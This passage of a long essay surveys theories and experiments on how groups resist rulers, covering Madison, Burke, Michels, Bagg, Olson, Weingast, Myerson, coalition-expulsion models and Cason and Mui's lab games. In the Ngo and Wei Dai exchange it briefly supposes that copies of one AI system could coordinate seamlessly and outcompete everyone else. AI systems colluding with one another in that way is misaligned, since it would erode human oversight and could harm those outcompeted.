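*The Federalist 51* and Burke differ over where resistance comes from. *The Federalist 51* relies on officials who defend their own office. Burke's House of Commons had all the legal powers it needed to defend itself, but the court bought off its members one at a time with pensions, so their ambition no longer gave them a reason to defend the House. The American constitution partly prevents this by barring members of Congress from holding other federal offices at the same time, but they may still want other things a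 president can give. Parties help, as Burke said, because they give members reasons to refuse private bargains. But when one party holds both the presidency and Congress, its members in Congress may defend their president instead of their own branch.

Teaching American History's *Federalist 10* notes that Madison used "party" as another word for "faction". Within a few years of writing the essay, he was organising a party with Thomas Jefferson because he thought Hamilton's policies were dangerous and could not stop them alone.

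### Who rules inside the group

The German sociologist Robert Michels was an active member of the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907. It was a mass party of workers, officially committed to democracy, so if any large organisation could govern itself democratically, this one should have. In *Political Parties* (1911), Michels accepted that workers needed an organisation because they were too weak to press any claim separately, but he argued that organisation would put a few of them in charge of the rest.

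A party's thousands of members cannot meet every day, and the party has to decide quickly during a fight, so the members appoint full-time officials. These officials learn law, finance and tactics that ordinary members have no time to learn, and they run the party's newspapers and funds. Members are busy, and often grateful, so they re-elect the same people. The officials now depend on the party for a living and become reluctant to risk the party for its founding aims. Michels summarized this as "Who says organization says oligarchy", which Encyclopedia.com's *Michels, Robert* gives as the core of his "iron law of oligarchy".

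Jo Freeman found unelected elites in groups that had no formal structure, and Michels found entrenched ones in a party that had plenty, so a group cannot avoid elites simply by adopting or rejecting formal structure. But one party, however large, is weak evidence for an iron law. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that large parties at least tend to fall under the control of their professional staff, and that workers who become full-time politicians usually stop being workers in any real sense. The American printers' union was one exception. For much of the twentieth century it had two internal parties that competed for its offices and regularly replaced each other in office, which is close to what Freeman recommended.

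A group run by an oligarchy can still restrain outsiders. A union boss whom nobody can remove may still be a formidable opponent for an employer, and he can decide faster than members could in a meeting. He is also easier to bribe. Burke's court would have to bribe a hundred members of Parliament if they were independent, but would need to satisfy only three or four leaders if the rest followed them.

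Jacob Levy, a political theorist at McGill University, is more concerned with what groups do to their members. In *Rationalism, Pluralism, and Freedom* (2014) he argued that liberals have always had two fears that they cannot fully reconcile. Those he calls rationalists fear the local power of churches, villages, guilds and families, and want a central state with general laws to free people from it. Voltaire, for example, hoped that a strong king would end the privileges of the nobles and the clergy. Those he calls pluralists fear the state and want strong groups to resist it. Levy thinks both dangers are real, but a state with the power to rescue a member from any group can also break any group that opposes it.

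The common reply to the worry that groups can oppress their own members is that members may leave. The freedom to leave protects someone in a chess club much better than someone whose family, job and home all belong to the same religious community. The people under Montesquieu's nobles often could not leave at all. He called Poland the most imperfect of aristocracies because its peasants were slaves to the nobility.

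Levy also asks whether voluntary associations are strong enough to replace the older bodies. Montesquieu's nobles, towns and courts had land, inherited offices and their own jurisdictions, while Tocqueville's associations have members and subscriptions and are subject to ordinary laws that the state can change. Any remedy for this weakness has a drawback, because the privileges that helped a lord defy the king also let him sit in judgement on his own tenants. Privilege was also a less reliable protection than it appears, because bodies that oppress the people beneath them may find nobody willing to defend them when the centre attacks. In 1789 the French revolutionaries began to abolish the nobles' jurisdictions, and by 1791 they had abolished the guilds as well. De Dijn explains that they saw the aristocracy as an oppressive caste, not as a defence of liberty.

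### Bagg on preventing capture

Samuel Bagg, an American political theorist, replies to several of these objections by giving groups a more limited job. In *The Dispersion of Power* (2024), he argues that the purpose of democracy is to prevent capture of the state, and rejects the idea that it lets a people rule itself. Robert Jubb explains in his review, *Avoiding Capture*, that according to Bagg people can recognise capture without agreeing on a full account of the common good. For example, if a construction firm has made an enormous profit from a railway that does not work, they can be fairly sure that something has gone wrong.

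More participation does not solve the problem by itself. Bagg's *Two Fallacies of Democratic Design* gives the example of California's Proposition 22, which took labour rights away from gig workers. Voters approved it after technology companies spent $205 million on the campaign. Smaller and friendlier forms of participation have the same weakness, because somebody has to set the agenda and choose the experts. Including ordinary people also makes the result look more legitimate.

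Bagg's alternative is countervailing power, built from unions and other mass organisations. He contrasts unions with schemes that let workers take part in running their firm, which usually consult workers as individuals within a structure that the managers designed. A union builds collective power outside that structure, which its members can use against the managers. Burke made the same argument against the court. Bagg also wants to break up monopolies and redistribute wealth, so that there is less power to resist.

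Bagg concedes to Michels that unions can be captured too. But he thinks they are harder to capture than most institutions, because they have narrow aims, often defined against a particular elite, and are built on small groups of people who know each other. They need enough internal democracy to hold leaders to their mission, but members do not have to vote on every decision. Bagg applies the same reasoning to political parties. He distrusts primary elections because they let a celebrity appeal directly to unorganised voters, bypassing the middle-ranking politicians who might have restrained him. Bagg's argument is a weaker answer to Levy, although a union with a narrow purpose has less hold over a member's life than a church or a village.

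Jubb admires the book but doubts that it should concentrate so much on the very rich. In Northern Ireland, for example, preventing capture also requires restraining religious groups, whose members may be mostly ordinary people. He also thinks Bagg pays too little attention to constitutions. He cites the political scientists Frances Rosenbluth and Ian Shapiro, who argue that the deliberately fragmented American government is part of the problem and that stronger parties would serve the public better. If they are right, the divisions that *The Federalist 51* recommends may give private interests more ways to influence government.

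Neil Gandhi argues in *Resisting 'State Capture' as a Democratic Priority* that only a very progressive government would carry out Bagg's programme, and that voters are unlikely to elect one until somebody has carried it out. He also doubts that anything except trade unions has had both the members and the staying power that the programme needs, and unions grew with an industrial economy that many countries never had. The first objection is weaker than it looks, since British unions grew up under governments that had banned them. Gandhi's other worries are harder to answer. If the definition of capture is loose, a government can accuse its opponents of it and suppress them. And Bagg does not explain well enough how to stop a successful countervailing power from capturing the state itself. The natural answer is to have several such powers with different interests, like Madison's variety of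 factions but with each of them organised.

### What the members must share

Burke wrote that men cannot act together without confidence in each other, and that this confidence requires common opinions, affections and interests. If people need all three, few coalitions will last, and those that do may be narrow. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, hopes that people can act together with less in common.

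Ngo compares centralised and distributed agents, using "agent" to mean anything that pursues goals, such as a person, a company, a country or an AI system. The parts of a centralised agent take direction from one place, while those of a distributed agent keep much more autonomy. He thinks centralised agents are more efficient but less robust, since they fail if somebody deceives or takes over their leader. He calls an ideal agent with both virtues "coalitional". *Coalitional Agency* gives the example of the United States, a coalition of states that has been balancing their rights against the benefits of central power since it was formed.

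Another of Ngo's arguments concerns two parties who merge their goals. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that, under assumptions which seem reasonable, the merged group should maximise a weighted sum of what its members want. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much of one cake as possible. If Alice gets a share *a* and the group gives her a weight *w*, it maximises *wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*). Alice therefore gets everything if *w* is more than one half, and Bob gets everything if it is less. If *w* is exactly one half, the group does not care who gets the cake, and the smallest bribe can sway it. No weight makes the group prefer an equal division. Ngo concludes that Alice and Bob should agree on a procedure rather than a joint goal. If one cuts and the other chooses, each can protect their own share without trusting the other, and they can reuse the procedure for cakes they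 have not yet thought of.

The theory is far from complete. Ngo calls the coalitional idea speculative and vague, and he has not formalised robustness, which is difficult because it means doing well in situations that nobody predicted. He also asks, as Hobbes did about covenants, what would make an agreement binding when nobody outside can enforce it. His tentative answer is that an agent that breaks its past self's promises gives its future self a reason to break the promises it makes now.

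Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on decision theory, questioned the division of agents into centralised and distributed. He asked where Ngo would put a group with no hierarchy whose members have exactly the same values, such as copies of one AI system. They would have no reason to lie to each other, so he expected them to coordinate easily and perhaps to outcompete everyone else. Calling such a group centralised would be misleading, because it is almost the opposite of a hierarchy whose members want different things.

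Ngo replied that people can share values without trusting each other. The citizens of a dictatorship may all hate the dictator and still be unable to act. They could appoint a leader, but then the regime need only deal with the leader. They could instead each hold what Ngo calls procedural values, such as honesty, which would make it easier for them all to learn how widespread the hatred is. People can share procedural values while wanting quite different things from life. In some small towns, farmers leave produce by the road with a box for the money, and buyers pay even though nobody is watching.

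Dai rejected both examples. He said the citizens do not share values in his sense, because most of them are selfish and would like somebody else to take the risk of removing the dictator. With the box, there is always a small chance that somebody will see a thief, and in a small town the loss of reputation would far outweigh the value of the vegetables. Ordinary game theory therefore explains the honesty. Dai allowed that ingrained rules might explain why people pay even when the whole town is away, but he doubted that such habits would have much influence when the stakes are very high.

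Dai sees the dictatorship as a free-rider problem, and Ngo sees it as a coordination problem. Selfishness alone does not settle which of them is right, since the villages that faced the levy were selfish too. But a village had to refuse the levy to keep its grain, whereas people who stay at home still benefit when a dictator falls. Dai's argument is therefore stronger on that example, and honest talk about how much everyone hates the regime would not be enough. He is probably right about the box as well. The farmers and fishermen whom Elinor Ostrom studied, who ran shared resources under their own rules, watched each other and fined offenders rather than relying on conscience alone.

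A stronger reply, from Ngo, is that identical goals help only if the members know their goals are identical. An agent that is unsure about the others would rather keep resources than hand them over, so the problems of mistrust return. Two AI systems might be able to prove to each other that they are copies. People cannot inspect one another's aims, but they can see whether a colleague kept his word, paid his share or took a post without his friends. This gives human groups a practical reason to base trust on rules of conduct, and it is why Burke could treat desertion as a test of character.

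## Formal models of rulers, individuals and coalitions

Wei Dai blamed selfishness for people's failure to remove a dictator they all hate, while Richard Ngo blamed the difficulty of knowing what others will do. Economists and political scientists have modeled both obstacles. They have also studied why anyone believes a ruler's promises, and which coalitions survive when their members can turn on one another.

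### Olson on large and small groups

Mancur Olson, an American economist, put the free-rider problem into a formula in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A member who receives a fraction *F* of the group's total gain *V* will act alone, at a cost *C* to himself, only if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*.

Suppose a road toll costs its users £10,000 in total, and a £1,000 campaign would be certain to end it. If five hauliers use the road equally, each stands to save £2,000, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still be £1,000 better off. If 5,000 carters use the road equally, each stands to save £2, and one who paid for the whole campaign would lose £998. If every carter gave 20 pence, they would cover the cost and each be £1.80 better off. But if each pound spent saves the group £10, a carter who gives a pound gets back a fifth of a penny, while a haulier gets back £2.

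The hauliers may still waste time waiting for one another to pay. If one of them uses the road much more than the rest, he will probably pay and the others will use the road without paying. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. Holland may have been in this position within the Dutch Republic.

Large numbers are an obstacle here because they divide a fixed saving into smaller shares. If each of the 5,000 carters stood to save £2,000, any one of them would pay for the campaign, however many others benefited. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell made this objection to Olson in 1988. Size matters when it shrinks each member's share or raises the cost of acting, and it often does both. Shirkers are also harder to notice in a large group.

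Olson's main explanation for how large groups organise was the selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a person contributes. Suppose the carters' association sells insurance that is worth £5 to each member and costs £2 to provide. If it charges £4, a carter gains £1 by joining, whatever he thinks of the toll. The association keeps £2 per member, so 500 members are enough to pay for the campaign. Olson thought the big American lobbies had grown this way. Farmers joined farm organisations for cheap insurance, doctors joined the American Medical Association for its journals and its help with malpractice suits, and many workers joined unions because their jobs required it.

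This solution has drawbacks. A carter who joined for the insurance may not know or care what the association does with its surplus, so its officials can spend it as they like, much as Michels described. An association that can take away a member's job also has the kind of power over him that worried Levy. And somebody has to set up the insurance scheme before it can pay for anything, work that most carters would rather leave to others. Olson saw federations as another possible solution. If the 5,000 carters belong to 500 depots of ten, the nine others in a depot will notice who has not paid, and they can make his working day unpleasant.

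Olson's inequality explains why Madison's large republic restrains a few rich creditors less than hundreds of scattered debtors, but it does not explain all political participation. Millions of people vote although one vote almost never decides an election, and many of the German left-wing activists whom Hager and colleagues studied enjoyed going to rallies. Duty and pleasure can outweigh a small burden, but they are less dependable when people risk prison.

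The same arithmetic applies to rulers. Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) compares "roving bandits", who steal and move on, with a "stationary bandit", who settles down, keeps other thieves out and takes regular taxes instead of plundering. In the river example, ten gangs cost 30 bushels and add 100 to the harvest, but no village would send a gang voluntarily. A lord who takes half of every harvest receives 50 of the extra 100 bushels, so he would pay for all ten gangs himself and still gain 20.

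This is a more exact version of Hobbes's claim that a sovereign gains nothing by weakening his subjects, and it shows when the claim fails. Suppose an ox is worth 10 bushels and its work yields the lord 1 bushel a year in tax. A lord who expects to rule for twenty years will leave the ox with its owner, but one who expects to rule for only five will take it. Even a secure lord chooses the tax that brings him the most, which is seldom the tax that leaves the villagers best off, so they still need some way to limit him.

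### Weingast on resisting together

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. His game has a ruler and two groups of citizens, such as merchants and farmers. The ruler takes from both groups, one or neither. Each group then decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. If both resist, the ruler gets nothing and loses office. If only one does, he keeps what he took.

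Suppose each group has 8 when the ruler leaves it alone, and holding office is worth 2 to him. If he robs a group, he gains 3 but the group loses 6, because people who fear robbery trade and plant less. Resistance reduces a group's payoff by 1 whether or not it succeeds. The table gives the payoffs to the ruler, the merchants and the farmers, in that order. If the ruler robs nobody, the payoffs are 2, 8 and 8.

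| What the groups do | Ruler robs both | Ruler robs only the farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither resists | 8, 2, 2 | 5, 8, 2 |
| Only the merchants resist | 8, 1, 2 | 5, 7, 2 |
| Only the farmers resist | 8, 2, 1 | 5, 8, 1 |
| Both resist | 0, 7, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |

When the ruler robs both groups, each does best by doing whatever the other does. A group that submits keeps 2 either way, while a group that resists gets 7 if the other joins in and 1 if it doesn't. An equilibrium is a set of choices that no group can improve on by changing only its own. There are therefore two equilibria in which each group's choice is certain, one where both resist and one where both submit. Resisting is worthwhile for a group that sees a better than 1 in 6 chance of the other joining. The river villages needed to be 62 per cent confident because they stood to lose more if resistance failed, and people whose ruler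 hangs failed rebels would need to be more confident still.

Robbing only the farmers works much better for the ruler. The merchants have 8 if they stand aside and 7 if they help, so they stand aside whatever the farmers do. The farmers foresee this and submit. The ruler gets 5, compared with 2 if he respects everyone's rights. If the three of them play only once, he will always rob somebody. The farmers would pay the merchants 2 for their help, but nobody could make them pay after the danger had passed.

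The merchants have more reason to help if the same situation arises every year. Suppose both groups expect that if either deserts the other, neither will ever help again, and the ruler will rob both every year. If the merchants desert, they save 1 this year but lose 6 in every later year. They will help as long as they give each year's income at least a seventh of the weight they give to the previous year's. A ruler who knows this robs nobody, because he would lose office if he did. Weingast called such limits self-enforcing because officials respect them out of self-interest, without needing an outside judge to compel them.

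But divide and rule can also last when the game is repeated. The ruler can rob the farmers every year and give the merchants 1 of the 3 he takes. He then has 4, the merchants 9 and the farmers 2. If he respected everyone's rights, the three would have 18 between them instead of 15, but the merchants would be worse off. They have no reason to change anything while they expect to remain his favourites. Weingast thought such asymmetries made it hard for citizens to solve the problem without some central way to reach agreement.

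The merchants' calculation changes if the ruler may turn on them. They have 9 as favourites and 2 as victims, so their average falls below 8 if they expect to be victims in more than one year out of seven. Weingast applied the game to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Charles II and James II had moved against the Whigs, partly by rewriting the charters of towns that elected members of Parliament, and most Tories had accepted this. James then attacked the Tories' hold on local office and the Church, and leading men of both parties joined together to replace him.

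Whigs and Tories still had to agree on which royal acts they would resist together in future. Each party would have preferred a rule that protected its own members and left the king free to deal with its rivals. Without an agreed rule, a king could choose measures that only one party regarded as an abuse. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed particular acts, such as raising taxes without Parliament's consent. A Tory who saw the king do one of these things could expect Whigs to object too, and could expect them to expect the same of him. The list gave neither party new strength, but it helped them coordinate, like the bell that might signal to the ten villages when to refuse the levy. A clear rule that both parties accept does this better than an ideal rule that they interpret differently.

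Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extended this argument to law in general. Ordinary people can punish wrongdoers by refusing to deal with them, but only if they agree about what counts as wrong. Some institution therefore has to announce a common standard, and people will rely on it only if it is stable, open, clear and general. Hadfield and Weingast admitted that they did not know how to create such an order in a country that lacks one. Luck and timing may be part of the answer, since Weingast (2005) noted in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often emerge from crises, which can convince a favoured group that it may be the next victim.

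A written constitution does not ensure that people will follow it. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimated that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of only sixteen years. We would expect such short lives if a constitution works only while powerful groups believe that others will defend it. But the game has one equilibrium with limited government and others in which the ruler robs people, so it fits almost any record of success and failure. It explains how limits on government can last but does not predict which countries will have them. Experimenters have since had people play versions of the game to see what they choose.

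The model also treats each group as a single person, which is a larger weakness. In reality there are thousands of farmers, and by Olson's reasoning each would rather let the others face the guards. Any agreement with the merchants is worth little until the farmers have an organisation that can get its members to act. Avner Greif and other economists modelled the medieval merchant guild as an organisation of this kind.

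Officials can also resist a ruler. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2021) models a ruler who needs administrators to carry out his orders. An administrator has reason to refuse an illegal order if he fears punishment after the ruler falls, and his decision also depends on what he expects other administrators to do. A human rights law can therefore restrain a ruler even if no court dares to convict him. Honour led Viscount Dorte to refuse to join a massacre, but men with less honour might also refuse if they thought that most governors would do the same and that those who obeyed would one day stand trial.

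### Myerson on why a ruler needs a council

A leader who wants to seize power must promise rewards to those who fight for him, but once he has won, he no longer needs most of them until somebody challenges him, so they have reason to doubt his promises. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argued that he can make his promises credible by giving his supporters the means to bring him down.

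To explain how a ruler governs between battles without the captains who won them, Myerson imagined pairs of peasants arriving at ripe fields. If both claim the harvest, they fight and both lose. If a recognised ruler awards it to one of them, that one claims it and the other gives way, because each expects the other to follow the ruler's decision. The ruler can charge for these decisions and needs hardly any soldiers. He holds this position because people agree that he is the ruler, and they recognise whoever won the last battle.

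In Myerson's numerical example, ruling an island brings in 90 a year. A challenger arrives about once every five years, and the ruler must then win a battle or lose everything. Fighting a battle costs each captain 5. The larger force is more likely to win, and equal forces have equal chances. Everyone discounts future income at 5 per cent a year. In equilibrium, each contender recruits 30 captains and promises each of them 2.5 a year after victory. The winner therefore pays out 75 of the 90 and keeps 15. Allowing for future battles, a captain's place at the winner's side is worth 10. He has a one in two chance of getting it, so his expected gain equals the 5 that fighting costs him.

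Once the battle is over, the ruler is tempted to break his promises. If he keeps them, his expected future income is worth 100 to him. If he stops paying everyone, he keeps the full 90 a year until the next challenger arrives and defeats him, which is worth 360. The captains can work this out before they fight. If the worst they can do to a ruler who cheats is refuse to fight for him next time, they will not believe his promises, and he will have no army.

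A ruler who deals with each captain separately has even less credibility. A captain who receives his own pay cannot see whether the ruler has dropped ten others, which would make defeat in the next battle more likely. Myerson called such a ruler absolute, and calculated that he cannot credibly recruit anyone if his rivals have more than about 12 captains. If the captains meet regularly, they all learn when he cheats one of them, since they at least notice when someone is missing. But if they can only refuse to fight in the next battle, the limit rises only to about 16. Myerson called this a weak court. In a strong court, the captains' loss of confidence brings a new challenge at once, and the ruler falls. Cheating is then worth nothing to him, while keeping his word is worth 100, so all 30 captains can believe him.

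A contender therefore does better if he creates a body that can depose him. He needs this body to win, though he would not want it afterwards. Myerson saw this as a general form of the English doctrine that sovereignty belongs to the king in Parliament, not to the king alone. In Myerson's model, the captains judge their ruler only on whether he has kept his bargain with them, and his power depends on their ability to do so. Hobbes, by contrast, thought that anyone able to judge the sovereign would be the real sovereign.

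Established rulers understand that meetings among their subordinates can threaten them. *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh's study of military coups, describes Ghana in 1978, when nearly all the senior commanders wanted to remove the head of state, General Acheampong. They could not all meet without him, because that would have looked like a plot. Acheampong then sent one general a letter criticising the military command. The general used it as an excuse to call meetings, and the officers removed Acheampong without bloodshed.

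The court protects only its members. If the captains do not care what happens to the peasants, the ruler can rob the peasants without losing their trust. Captains who ruled as equals, without a leader, would also have reason to keep their number small, because each new member would take a full share of the revenue. In the example, competing oligarchies would have 18 members each, while a single leader would recruit 30 captains. Myerson thought this helped to explain why some Enlightenment philosophers expected more equality before the law from a strong king than from a powerful aristocracy, a hope that Levy's rationalists shared.

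Protection may still spread beyond a ruler's supporters. A ruler who has always promised to obey a constitution may alarm his supporters by breaking it, even if the breach harms somebody else, because they will wonder whether he will keep his other promises. Myerson gave the example of Henry II of England, who took the throne after a civil war and had to assure former supporters of both sides that he would treat them equally. The common law developed partly from this need around 1160, and later generations extended its protection to many more people.

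Stalin is the obvious difficulty for Myerson's model, since he killed many of the people who had helped him to power. Myerson replied that an established tyrant can spread so much suspicion that his supporters are afraid to unite against him, but that nobody would knowingly help such a man gain power. On this account, Stalin's early allies misjudged him. That is plausible, but it is a large concession, because people often misjudge ambitious colleagues and nothing in the model protects those who do. The model also assumes that every ruler will eventually face a challenge he can survive only with willing help.

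Many rulers try to avoid depending on a strong court. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys research on how dictators guard against palace coups and mass protest. Dictators often accept a weaker government to make their own position safer. They appoint loyal people to jobs that need competent ones, and restrict the media even though this makes their own bureaucracy less efficient.

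A council's voting rule can also affect whether it keeps the peace. *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers* (Li, Roland and Xie, 2022) models a king's council whose members can fight for the throne, and whose king can ask the council to approve the persecution of a member. In this model, only a unanimity rule guarantees peace. Under any other rule, there can be an equilibrium in which every member fights for the throne in every period, probably because a member whom the others can vote to destroy is safer as king. A council that can depose a ruler may therefore fail to keep the peace if the ruler can use its votes to destroy his rivals one by one.

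### Which coalitions last

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin asked in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008) which supporters can safely stay together when no court or constitution protects them from one another. Selectorate theory, another approach to rulers and their supporters, starts instead from how many supporters a ruler needs.

In one model, each person has a known amount of power, such as guns, money or followers. Any group with more than half of the total power can expel everyone else. Those who remain face the same choice, and the expulsions continue until no group with enough power to expel the others wants to do so. Everyone mainly wants to belong to the final ruling group. Its members also want the group's total power to be as small as possible, because each member's share of the spoils depends on his share of that power. Above all, nobody can make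 a binding promise not to expel his partners later.

Suppose three people, called Three, Four and Five, have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them hold more than half of the total of 12 and can expel the third. If Three and Four expelled Five, Four would hold 4 of the remaining 7 and could then expel Three. Three foresees this and refuses to join. For the same reason, Three refuses to join Five against Four, and Four refuses to join Five against Three, because Five would hold 5 of the remaining 8 or 9. All three therefore stay together, although each would prefer a smaller group and none trusts the others.

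If Ten, who has a power of 10, joins the group, the total is 22. Three, Four and Five expel him, since they have 12 between them and already know that they will be safe with one another afterwards. Ten is twice as strong as Five, the next strongest, but his strength makes him too dangerous for anyone to take as an ally. If he and Five expelled the other two, he would hold 10 of the remaining 15 and could then expel Five. If he had two partners instead, he would still be stronger than both together, since the strongest pair has 9.

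Ten might do better with less power. If he could give up 8 of his 10 units, the four powers would be 2, 3, 4 and 5. He, Three and Four would then have 9 of the 14 units, enough to expel Five. None of them could safely betray the others afterwards, for the same reason as before. But he would have to give up the 8 units irreversibly, because the others could not rely on a promise not to use them.

The same reasoning works for larger numbers. Suppose the ten river villages are almost equally strong. Two villages are never safe together, because the slightly stronger one can expel the other. Three are safe, because any two that expelled the third would then be unsafe themselves. Groups of four, five or six are not safe, because in each, some three villages hold more than half of the power. Seven are safe, because any three hold less than half of the power, and any four, five or six that expelled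 the rest would later break up. Of the ten villages, seven would therefore expel three and then stop. A small change can alter the outcome. If the river later destroyed three of the seven, the remaining four would no longer be safe.

Binding promises would not make all these people better off, because Three and Four could then agree to expel Five and share power safely. In the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, Five survives only because his colleagues do not trust each other. The political scientist William Riker predicted in 1962 that, in contests where one side wins what the other loses, people who can make binding agreements will form coalitions just large enough to win. Ngo hoped that honesty and other procedural values would help people act together, but reliable promises also help plotters. Whether such promises help people outside a coalition depends on what its members have promised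 to do.

The assumption about promises is also the main difference from the models of Weingast and Myerson, in which people keep their word because those they cheat can retaliate. A robbed farmer is still there next year, and a cheated captain can complain at court. In the model of expulsions, the victims lose all their power and never return. The survivors have seen what happened, so reputation may still matter among them, but they have fewer people left to help them. Coalitions should therefore be easier to hold together where losing a dispute means losing a budget or an election than where it means exile or death.

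Other assumptions also limit how well the model describes politics. It assumes that people know each other's power exactly, though few real plotters do. It also assumes that they think several expulsions ahead, whereas a short-sighted Three might join Four against Five and discover his mistake later. Finally, the winners lose nothing by expelling somebody and do not take over his power, whereas a real faction that removes a general may acquire his army.

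The Soviet leadership of the 1920s shows how much depends on these assumptions. Stalin, Zinoviev and Kamenev combined against Leon Trotsky, who had built the Red Army and looked to many like Lenin's natural successor. This resembles the expulsion of Ten. But Stalin controlled party appointments and used them to fill the party with people who owed him their careers. He then turned on Zinoviev and Kamenev with the help of Nikolai Bukharin, and removed Bukharin from the leadership in 1929. In the model, too, the balance that protects the remaining three when they make their agreement may not last. If Five's power grows to 8 after Ten has gone, he has more than Three and Four together and can expel both.

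If one person has more power than all the others together, no coalition can restrain him. In the example, Ten would need more than 12 units to reach that position. He is certain to lose everything with 10 units but rules alone with 13. His rivals therefore have to act before he passes 12, and he has a strong reason to hide his growth or keep them apart until then. After that, joint resistance of the kind Weingast described would fail even if everyone took part.

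Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin treat a person's power as his own, but most political power consists of other people's obedience. A ruler with 13 units of power may have 13 regiments, whose officers can talk to each other, wonder whether he will pay them and refuse to march. Myerson's argument then applies within the ruler's own forces, and he is secure only as long as the officers expect one another to obey.

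## Laboratory experiments on resisting leaders and choosing authorities

Weingast's game has several equilibria, and theory alone is not enough to predict which one real players will reach. The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui have paid students to play the game, with one student as the ruler. Other economists have studied what people do when they can choose between punishing one another and leaving punishment to a single person.

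### Dividing two subordinates

In Cason and Mui's version, a leader has two subordinates, who face the same payoffs as the merchants and farmers in the example of Weingast's model. If the leader robs nobody, he gets 6 and each subordinate gets 8. If he robs one and shares the gain with the other, he gets 8, the victim gets 2 and the beneficiary gets 9. He can also rob both and share nothing. Resisting costs each subordinate 1 and works only if both do it, in which case they get 7 each and the leader gets nothing.

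A selfish beneficiary who plays only once will stand aside, like Weingast's merchants. Letting her talk to the victim should make no difference, because she would have no reason to keep a promise to help.

Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, found that leaders were more likely to rob nobody when their subordinates could communicate. Two of their treatments involved 144 people at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia, who played 50 rounds with partners reassigned at random each time. The instructions avoided loaded words, so "Person 1" chose an "earnings square" and the other two chose X or Y. When the subordinates could not communicate, leaders robbed nobody in only 7 per cent of cases. When they could tell each other whether they intended to resist, the figure rose to between 25 and 37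 per cent, depending on whether they communicated before or after the leader's decision.

The likely reason is that some beneficiaries disliked the robbery enough to pay to stop it. A victim can usually believe an offer of help, because a selfish beneficiary wants the robbery to succeed and gains nothing by pretending to oppose it. But in treatments where the leaders could read the messages, the leaders used them to choose whom to rob, and the subordinates wrote differently.

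### Facing the same leader again

Weingast thought that people who expect to meet again can protect one another. Cason and Mui (2012) tested this with another 378 people in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. Some groups of three stayed together for 50 rounds and others for eight. For a third set, the experimenter rolled an eight-sided die after every round and broke up the groups on an 8, so they lasted eight rounds on average. The table shows results after the first 20 rounds, with the earlier games between strangers for comparison. "Joint resistance" is the share of divide-and-rule robberies that both subordinates resisted.

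| How long a group lasted | Leader robbed somebody, no messages | Leader robbed somebody, with messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Eight on average, random end | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Fifty rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

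Leaders mostly stopped trying to rob both subordinates at once after the first ten rounds. The subordinates defeated 69 per cent of these attempts in those rounds, and more than 95 per cent of later robberies had only one victim. So people with the same grievance coordinated fairly well, even though some of them could not communicate.

Divide and rule was much harder to stop. Repetition without messages clearly reduced robbery only in the groups that lasted 50 rounds. It had no detectable effect in the groups that ended at random, where leaders still robbed somebody 88 per cent of the time. By Weingast's reasoning, these groups should have been able to restrain their leaders. With these payoffs, subordinates can sustain mutual defence if they weight the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one, and the die gave them a seven in eight chance of another round.

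Cason and Mui's explanation is that repetition also allows the leader to retaliate. Suppose he robs Ann and shares the gain with Beth. If Beth resists, he can rob her in the next round and share the gain with Ann. Beth may therefore not resist if she doubts that Ann would do the same for her. Leaders did retaliate in this way. In nine of the eight-round games in which robbery became routine, the beneficiary had resisted alone in the first round, and in eight of those nine the leader robbed her next. Yet a beneficiary's resistance sometimes helped end the robbery. In 30 of the eight-round games, the leader tried robbery and later gave it up, and in 26 of those the beneficiary had resisted.

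In another treatment, Cason and Mui shuffled the subordinates' labels every round, so the leader could not tell which of them had helped the victim. Beneficiaries then resisted 30 per cent of robberies instead of 13 per cent, and joint resistance rose from 8 to 25 per cent, although nobody could send messages. An organisation can give its members similar anonymity. For example, if a union complains in its own name, an employer may not know which worker to punish.

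The beneficiaries in these games had reason to fear that helping would make them the next victim. Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, model the opposite fear, that a bystander who does not help may be next. In their theory, bystanders judge whether an attack comes from a particular quarrel or begins a wider campaign. If they think it is only a quarrel, they stay out and the victim surrenders. The Tories who abandoned James II had come to believe that they were seeing a wider campaign.

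Messages reduced robbery whether or not the groups stayed together. Between strangers, they reduced it about as much as 50 rounds with the same partners and no messages. The beneficiary's message mattered most. When only the victim announced that he would resist, he and the beneficiary both resisted less than 4 per cent of the time. A victim almost always wants help, so the beneficiary learns little from his announcement. When both announced that they would resist, both did so 48 to 70 per cent of the time.

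The joint resistance figures in the table understate how much messages helped, because leaders who met resistance early often stopped robbing. Those still robbing after round 20 were mostly the ones whose earlier robberies had succeeded. In the first round of the 50-round games, messages raised joint resistance from 25 to 81 per cent.

Still, leaders whose subordinates could exchange messages robbed somebody about half the time, and results varied widely. In the 50-round games with messages, the rate was 10 per cent in one session and 94 per cent in another. Such variation is to be expected in a game with several equilibria, but it makes averages over six sessions rough.

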